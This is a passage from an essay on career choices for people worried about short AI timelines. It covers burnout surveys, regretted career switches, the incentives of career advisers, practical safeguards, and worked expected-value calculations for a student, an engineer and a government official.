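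| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Challenges at least moderately reduce effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. The usual problem was long-running strain in people who could still do their jobs.

People who struggle may be more likely to answer such a survey, while those who have already left the field are probably missing from it. The survey also can't show that short timelines cause the strain. A commenter on the 2026 post noted that 51 percent of postdocs in a *Nature* survey had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and suggested that long hours, status competition and insecure jobs explain much of the distress in both groups. Another commenter thought working on possible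 catastrophes adds a burden of its own. Both could be right, but if job insecurity causes much of the distress, a two-year contract may protect the graduate better than a therapist who understands AI risk.

Some individual accounts do connect the distress to timelines. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person compares the timelines to a terminal diagnosis and says antidepressants helped. *The particular loneliness* describes changing the subject with friends to avoid alarming them, then feeling guilty about it.

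Greenberg compares constant overwork to sprinting an entire race. If longer hours raised someone's output by 20 percent but caused a six-month collapse every two years, she would produce 10 percent less than at an ordinary pace. Overwork increases total output only if the deadline comes before the collapse, so it is a bet on when the deadline will come, and a riskier one than choosing a fellowship over a PhD.

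There seems to be no survey of whether people who changed course because of short timelines regret it. In a rare account of severe regret, one person describes leaving a career working with children after joining an effective altruism reading group and a fellowship in 2020. The new work made them unproductive and unhappy for years, and when they tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well. They said they would pay about a third of their net worth to undo it all. They mention short timelines only in passing, but their case shows that burnout can damage a person's old career as well as the new one.

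### Long preparation

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes preparation that went well but didn't lead to a job. Its writer, a software developer in Canada with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford, was burnt out from coding by early 2023. They won scholarships for a master's degree that many people in interesting policy jobs had taken, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, sent research summaries to a senior official, and finished with a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies. They didn't get a single interview, and stopped applying a year after the internship ended.

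Throughout, officials and researchers had told the writer how qualified they sounded. The writer still can't reconcile that praise with the rejections, but praise from people who aren't hiring is weak evidence that an applicant will be hired. One application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the writer had worked on, and they had no good answer. They are now embarrassed that they assumed a clear need meant there would be jobs. Before they enrolled, someone hiring for those jobs could have told them how many there were and whether a master's would be enough. The writer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, partly because the degree reminded them what it felt like to be good at something.

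People can also keep preparing because stopping is uncomfortable. A student gets regular praise and clear goals, while an applicant mostly gets rejections. The people with relevant doctorates who thought they still needed some time in consulting were probably doing this. One sign is that the planned end point gets pushed back, as when a master's meant to be the last step becomes preparation for a PhD. Another is that the person can't name an employer who has asked for the next qualification.

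Prestige is a harder motive to detect because there are also good arguments for the prestigious choice. Lawsen describes a job at a trading firm that offers fun puzzles, a lot of money and the admiration of clever friends, and may also be excellent training. He doesn't think these attractions count against the job. A person can test their motive by asking whether they would take the same training at a place nobody had heard of.

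People can also lose motivation during training. The Canadian writer struggled to keep reading policy research after months without an interview, and fell behind. A doctoral student whose friends and supervisor care about something else may lose interest more gradually. If she hasn't read anything about AI risk by choice for three months, she should find out whether she is tired or no longer cares. Losing interest isn't a moral failing, but it removes her original reason for the training.

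### Planning for a longer career

One argument for patience is that careers are getting longer. In a forum post from April 2023, one writer pointed out that many people in Britain used to retire at about 60, while younger workers will probably have to wait until 68 for a state pension. The writer had left a PhD at 23 after a few months, exhausted and anxious, and worked in hospitality for nearly a year. They then completed most of a different PhD, moved into policy, and had just found their first job loosely aligned with effective altruism at 30. They said these experiences were useful and urged others not to panic if their twenties went the same way.

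Retiring at 68 instead of 60 matters more for people who start training later in life. By the break-even formula for a known deadline, it lowers the required gain from 16 to 12.5 percent for a five-year PhD started at 23, and from 43 to 20 percent for a three-year degree started at 50. But a graduate who expects her planning horizon to end in the 2030s gains nothing from retiring later.

A first-year economics PhD student objected in the comments that if AGI were ten years away, the degree would take half the time left. The writer replied that an existential catastrophe during the PhD was probably unlikely, and that broad skills still made sense because nobody could say which jobs to train for if AI replaced the current ones. The student correctly answered that the argument didn't require a catastrophe during the degree, only too little time to use it afterwards. The writer's point about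 broad skills is sounder, but it supports a short, general course at least as well as a long one.

The post is more convincing on readiness. The writer thinks forcing themselves into demanding work at 23 would have prolonged their recovery and delayed their career further. Another commenter, aged 32, had left university feeling worthless and took a temporary job at a printer manufacturer, with patient colleagues and manageable work. The job restored some self-respect, though it built no career capital in the usual sense. On any timeline, someone too unwell to do a hard job loses little by taking an easier one until they recover.

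### Whether five years on AI sets a person back

The 2025 primer from 80,000 Hours encourages people who are undecided to try working on AI for five years. It argues that this "most likely won't set you back", because AI will be a big deal even if it doesn't transform the world by then, and that most people can probably return to their previous path. It gives no data on people who have tried this.

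The loss need not be large. Pay for Americans aged 25 to 34 typically grows 3.3 percent a year, so someone who spent five years working on AI and then returned to her old job at her old pay would earn about 15 percent less than if she had stayed. An engineer who had trained and tested AI models would probably lose nothing, because ordinary technology companies want those skills. If AI had automated much of her old job in the meantime, staying wouldn't have protected her either.

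The claim is weaker for people whose old path depends on continuous progress. An academic economist who publishes nothing in economics for five years can't easily compete for the posts her classmates now hold. A doctor in training may lose a place that is hard to win back. According to the primer, the field is also polarised and prominent people face close scrutiny, which could matter to a civil servant who has to look neutral when they return. Someone who leaves burnt out may not be able to return to their old career at all, as the person who had worked with children found.

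In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a Harvard student from abroad writes that they would probably have dropped out by their third year, but needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the United States. The student counted about ten people in Boston who had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years. Those who dropped out took a much larger risk, since students on leave can usually return.

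Five years in a technical safety job would probably not set the graduate back much. She might fall behind if she spent those years on short fellowships and published nothing, but she would know which of these was happening well before the fifth year.

### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

Advisers and training programmes get more readers, applicants and grants when people feel that time is short. If AGI comes late, most of the harm falls on the people who left degrees and jobs. The blogger titotal made a related complaint about the *AI 2027* scenario. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, he thinks such forecasts lead people to base serious life decisions on a poor model, and he prefers plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. The reply questions whether that preference is as reasonable as it sounds. Staying in a five-year programme also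 relies on a forecast, though staying by mistake usually does less damage to a person's own prospects than leaving by mistake.

80,000 Hours, which considers itself a fieldbuilder, acknowledges in its profile on fieldbuilding that advice can push people into work that does less good than their alternatives. It has seen this happen but believes good outcomes are much more common. It argues that advice mostly prompts people to think about their careers, and that they tend to notice when a suggestion doesn't suit them.

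The second argument fails in the cases that matter most. The person who left work with children had noticed clear signs that the change was bad for them, but wrote that calculations and articles, including 80,000 Hours' own, had persuaded them to override those signs. The profile also cites a survey of several hundred people in AI safety, over 60 percent of whom named a fieldbuilding project as one of the main influences on their choice of path. But a survey of people in the field leaves out those who were influenced in the same way and left.

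The same person complained that organisations treat changes of career plan as a measure of success, and asked how they would count a change that turned out badly. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff called the account heartbreaking, pointed to the organisation's articles on personal fit and on having other goals in life, and promised to look for ways to reach the people who needed that advice. The reply was kind but didn't answer the question about counting. Advisers could answer it by keeping track of everyone who switched, over several years, and publishing how many went back and what condition they were in.

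Advisers also bear some of the harm when early entry goes wrong. In *Less Wronger numb89's Shortform*, a commenter urges caution about leaving university in response to *AI 2027*, fearing that people who regretted it would become a scandal for the whole community. Some advisers, including Lawsen, have also argued against haste.

Even an honest adviser's interests can differ from the reader's. Suppose 100 people take advice to try switching to AI safety work, 15 of them go on to do far more good than before, and the other 85 lose a year each. The advice could be excellent for the world and bad for most of the people who took it. The Canadian writer accepts this tradeoff and thinks many people have to try and fail for some to help with AI. Others might not accept it, so they should hear the odds first.

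### Safeguards

**Savings** give people time to search for a job and let them leave a bad one. Someone who spends 80 percent of their take-home pay needs two years to save six months of expenses, while someone who spends 60 percent needs nine months. At a hazard rate of 0.2, delaying direct work for two years just to save money would have to raise later impact by 49 percent to break even, so it is usually better to save from a paid job in the field. Short timelines make retirement savings less important, but people still need money for near-term expenses such as rent. The person who compared short timelines to a terminal diagnosis had moved into AI work and was still saving for retirement.

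**A fallback job** is worth little unless the person has checked that it exists. The person who wanted to return to working with children had also counted on family support, and both plans failed for unexpected reasons. A nurse can keep up her registration and work occasional shifts, an employee can ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning, and a student can ask for a leave of absence, which many universities allow. These arrangements take some time and money. Choosing a role mainly because other employers would value it can be a bigger sacrifice, since the person may give up a job where they would do more good.

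**Part-time involvement** during a detour helps people keep their motive and contacts. The Harvard student designed their own major, which they estimate freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. Half a day a week is about a tenth of a PhD student's working time. If all of it came out of her thesis and delayed a five-year degree by six months, the expected value of her later work would fall by nearly 10 percent at a hazard of 0.2. She would lose much less if the outside project could become a thesis chapter.

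**Reviews** catch slow failures, but they can also unsettle someone who is doing well. 80,000 Hours' primer suggests trying a best guess and re-evaluating after 3 to 12 months, or after one to two years in a good job. In 80,000 Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, Lawsen describes people who put little energy into excellent jobs because they are always looking for something better. Rodriguez had worked for six or seven years without staying anywhere longer than 12 months. Lawsen recommends committing to the best option for a fixed period and reconsidering early only for a very good reason.

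The graduate can do both by spending an hour every three months checking a written list of triggers, and reopening the whole decision once a year or when one of them occurs. She should write the list before she starts, while she has no job or degree to defend. It might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Six months in a job with no detailed criticism from anyone senior | Ask for another mentor, and start applying elsewhere if nothing changes in three months |
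| Savings fall below three months' spending | Apply for ordinary paid work |
| Poor sleep or dread of work for most of two months | See a doctor, take leave or cut hours before making any career decision |
| An employer would now hire her for the job she is training for | Compare the offer with finishing the course |
| She wants to extend her training | Send three applications first |
| Her chance of finishing before the deadline falls by a third | Redo the break-even calculation |

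A new forecast alone isn't on the list, because most revisions wouldn't change what she should do. An overall time limit also helps. One person with a comfortable corporate job in a middle-income country, far from the main AI safety centres, was considering moving into the field. They assumed the move would probably fail and welcomed the advice to set a hard deadline for going back, though they disliked thinking about it.

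## Three worked decisions

Three invented people show how the parts of the calculation fit together. A student has two years of college left, a software engineer has a PhD offer, and a 50-year-old government official is considering a year-long course. Each wants to reduce risks from AI. Every figure below for their horizons, probabilities and output is an assumption chosen to keep the sums easy.

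All three initially assign a 30 percent chance to a planning horizon of 3 years, 40 percent to 8 years, and 30 percent to 25 years. One unit of output is what the student or the engineer would achieve in a year of direct work starting now. A plan's score is its average output across the three horizons, weighted by their probabilities.

Direct work counts as one unit a year throughout, so a figure above one after training means the person achieves more per year than if they had spent the training years in the job.

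The longest horizon would end in about 2051, close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) notes that the institute's definition is demanding and, among its requirements, limits the AI's cost to five times that of a person.

A second set of probabilities, 60, 30 and 10 percent, suits someone who gives most weight to this autumn's forecasts. The simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues place the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between about July 2027 and mid-2028. Treating that event as the deadline would justify putting more than 60 percent on the shortest horizon, unless one expects a slowdown.

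*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and finds that most were too slow. Leaders of AI companies were a little too fast, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. This is a reason to move towards the second set. However, many of these forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue. The data on real research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* are a reason to keep some weight on 25 years.

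### The student

The student could leave college for a safety job now. If he finishes his degree first, he does no direct work for two years and then achieves 1.5 units a year.

| Horizon | Probability | Enter now | Finish college first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |
| 25 years | 0.3 | 25 × 1 = 25 | 23 × 1.5 = 34.5 |
| Expected total | | 0.9 + 3.2 + 7.5 = **11.6** | 0.45 + 3.6 + 10.35 = **14.4** |

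Finishing is better by a comfortable margin, and remains better as long as he achieves more than about 1.21 units a year after graduating.

His lead nearly disappears with the second set of probabilities. It becomes a deficit if he also thinks that work matters more when AI arrives early, and gives each year on the shortest horizon triple weight.

| Assumptions | Enter now | Finish college first |
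|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.8 + 2.4 + 2.5 = **6.7** | 0.9 + 2.7 + 3.45 = **7.05** |
| The same, with years on the shortest horizon counted three times | 5.4 + 2.4 + 2.5 = **10.3** | 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.45 = **8.85** |
| The same again, but he needs a year to find the job | 3.6 + 2.1 + 2.4 = **8.1** | 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.45 = **8.85** |

A result of 7.05 against 6.7 is too close to rely on. Caplan's estimates imply that the last two years of college raise pay by about 38 percent, and if the student's output rose by 38 percent instead of 50, entering now would win by 6.7 to 6.5. Entering now would also win if his forecast were slightly shorter. The plans tie when he gives the three-year horizon a probability of about 68 percent and keeps the probabilities of the other two in the same proportion.

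The extra weight he gives the early years matters more than the forecast's exact date. For entering now to be the better plan, he would have to weight the early years more than seven times as heavily as later ones under the first set of probabilities, but only 1.4 times as heavily under the second.

A weight of three may be too high for a beginner, because Forethought's case for acting on short timelines is strongest for people who already know the field.

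Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, takes the opposite view. She used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when listeners who were building career capital asked whether they should switch to AI safety. She now tells them to switch, because humanity could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months.

Suppose the student accepts her date and shortens his three-year horizon to 18 months. On the second set of probabilities, with no extra weighting, entering now falls to 5.8 units and finishing his degree to 6.15. The gap is the same as before because the shorter horizon reduces his contribution equally under both plans. If he finishes, he has a 60 percent chance of graduating too late to help at all. Her argument would still persuade him if he thought even a beginner's work next year was unusually valuable.

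His case depends on the assumption that he could start useful work almost at once. The table's last row shows that even with the short forecast and the triple weighting, finishing is better if he needs a year to find a job. A search of about eight months makes the two plans equal. He would avoid this delay after graduating if he looked for work during his final year.

He can test the assumption without leaving college by applying this term to about ten jobs and fellowships that would start next summer. If nobody interviews him, he probably can't get hired yet. If he gets an offer, he should ask the employer whether he could start later, and the college whether he could take a year's leave instead of dropping out.

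Summer work also narrows the gap. Working two three-month summers at his ordinary rate of one unit a year would add half a unit. With the short forecast and the triple weighting, that raises the total for finishing from 8.85 to 9.95, compared with 10.3 for leaving.

### The engineer

The engineer can already write good software, and she has offers of a job at a safety organisation and a place on a five-year PhD. She expects to achieve half a unit a year during the PhD and two units a year afterwards. The last column shows what happens if AI systems take over much of what the PhD taught her, so that she achieves only 1.2 units a year afterwards.

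| Horizon | Probability | Job now | PhD, then 2 a year | PhD, then 1.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 8 | 2.5 + 3 × 2 = 8.5 | 2.5 + 3 × 1.2 = 6.1 |
| 25 years | 0.3 | 25 | 2.5 + 20 × 2 = 42.5 | 2.5 + 20 × 1.2 = 26.5 |
| Expected total | | 0.9 + 3.2 + 7.5 = **11.6** | 0.45 + 3.4 + 12.75 = **16.6** | 0.45 + 2.44 + 7.95 = **10.84** |

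The plans tie at about 1.3 units a year, so she should do the PhD if she expects two and take the job if she expects 1.2.

Her forecast matters less than this figure. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the shortest, middle and longest horizons, the PhD still beats the job by 7.7 to 6.7 if it doubles her later output. The five-year degree comes out ahead because she does some useful research even on the shortest horizon, and the longest one still contributes a lot at 10 percent.

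More than three quarters of the 16.6 comes from the 25-year horizon, on which she has to stay twice as productive for 20 years as she would have been without the PhD. But on the first set of probabilities, the PhD breaks even if her output stays at two units for only three years and four months after she graduates, then falls back to one.

Even that is hard to count on. Sohl-Dickstein warned in a talk, reported in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), that a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work. He advised young researchers to choose topics that benefit from growing computing power. A thesis on how to check the work of AI researchers might gain value as models improve, while one that consists mainly of experiments run by hand probably wouldn't.

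The 1.2 column also favours the job by keeping its output at one unit a year. If AI systems can do much of what a new PhD does, they can probably do much of what an experienced engineer does too. Suppose that after five years they cut her output by the same 40 percent on either path. The job would then yield 3, 6.8 and 17 units on the three horizons, for an expected 8.72, compared with 10.84 for the PhD. She should take the job only if automation reduces the PhD's advantage over the job by more than that.

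So her decision depends on whether the degree would teach her skills that the job wouldn't and that AI systems won't soon have. She can get some evidence in a weekend by taking a project that one of the supervisor's students finished in their second year, giving an AI agent the original question, and seeing how far it gets. Then she can ask the supervisor and the employer what a person would still have had to contribute, and whether she would get to practise it with them. One project proves little, but she will learn more from it than from another general forecast.

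She should also ask how soon she could start safety research. Even in the pessimistic case, where she later produces only 1.2 units a year and the job stays at one, producing 0.8 units a year during the degree instead of 0.5 would raise the PhD's total to about 12.2 units, enough to reverse the decision again.

### The official

The official already works on technology policy and achieves five units a year. He wants to take a year-long, full-time course on AI, during which he would do no direct work. The course would raise his output by 10 percent, to 5.5 units a year. He expects to retire at 65, so his horizon is at most 15 years, even if AI timelines are longer.

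| Horizon | Probability | Keep working | Take the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 5.5 = 11 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 7 × 5.5 = 38.5 |
| 15 years, then retirement | 0.3 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 14 × 5.5 = 77 |
| Expected total | | 4.5 + 16 + 22.5 = **43** | 3.3 + 15.4 + 23.1 = **41.8** |

The official should keep working, though that option comes out ahead by less than 3 percent. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spends a year becoming 20 percent more productive makes up for the lost year in roughly four or five years. The correct figure is five, counted from the end of the training. A 10 percent gain takes twice as long, so the official would need ten years of work after the course, and he has that many only on his longest horizon.

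His figure of five units doesn't affect the choice, because a higher figure would raise both totals in the same proportion. It would only increase how much he loses by choosing the wrong option.

His decision depends on the assumed 10 percent gain, because the course breaks even at about 13 percent. That estimate may be too low if the course would lead to a different job. If it gave him a 20 percent chance of a job in which he could achieve twice as much, and otherwise changed nothing, his expected gain would be 20 percent and the course would come out ahead, 45.6 to 43.

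But he may not need the course to get that job. 80,000 Hours often meets experienced people who want to move into policy and wrongly believe they need another degree first. Several months of focused reading and meeting people are usually enough, and he should need less because he already works in policy. He could save a year by asking whoever hires for the post whether they would consider him today and, if not, what he would have to learn.

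He should also ask whether he could study part-time. If he could keep up about a quarter of his normal work during the course, the two plans would come out roughly equal. If he could keep up half, the course would score higher, at 44.3 to 43.

The timing is also a reason to stay at work. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) says superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. He thinks most people without technical skills should work on plans that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. His suggestions include pressing AI companies and California's government to slow or pause development. He would lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as this summer's attack on Hugging Face.

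An official probably can't campaign for a pause, but he may be one of the people campaigners have to convince. A full-time course would take him away during those months. If he gave the coming year's work double weight, staying would come out ahead, 48 to 41.8.

### Questions to work through

Readers can do the same with their own figures, ideally on one page.

1. **After what event would my work stop making much difference?** Choose a short, a medium and a long horizon, and give each a probability. Cap the longest at retirement.
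2. **What direct work could I start within three months?** Use a real offer if possible. Without one, subtract the likely length of the search.
3. **What would I achieve during the detour, and each year afterwards?** Compare yourself with someone who spent the same time in the job, and allow for skills that AI systems may take over.
4. **Which plan has the higher expected total?** Work out each horizon separately before averaging. Then try the sum again with extra weight on the years that seem most important.
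5. **Which number would reverse the result if I changed it by a believable amount?** Find the value at which the plans tie. If no believable change reverses the result, stop calculating and act on it.
6. **What could I learn about that number in a few weeks?** Send some applications, try a small project, or ask someone who hires for the job. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, uses a similar sum for job searches: two extra months are worth it if they lead to a two-year job that pays 10 percent more.
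7. **If the totals are still close, which plan could I more easily undo?** Choose that one, unless the other suits you much better, and write down what would make you run the numbers again.
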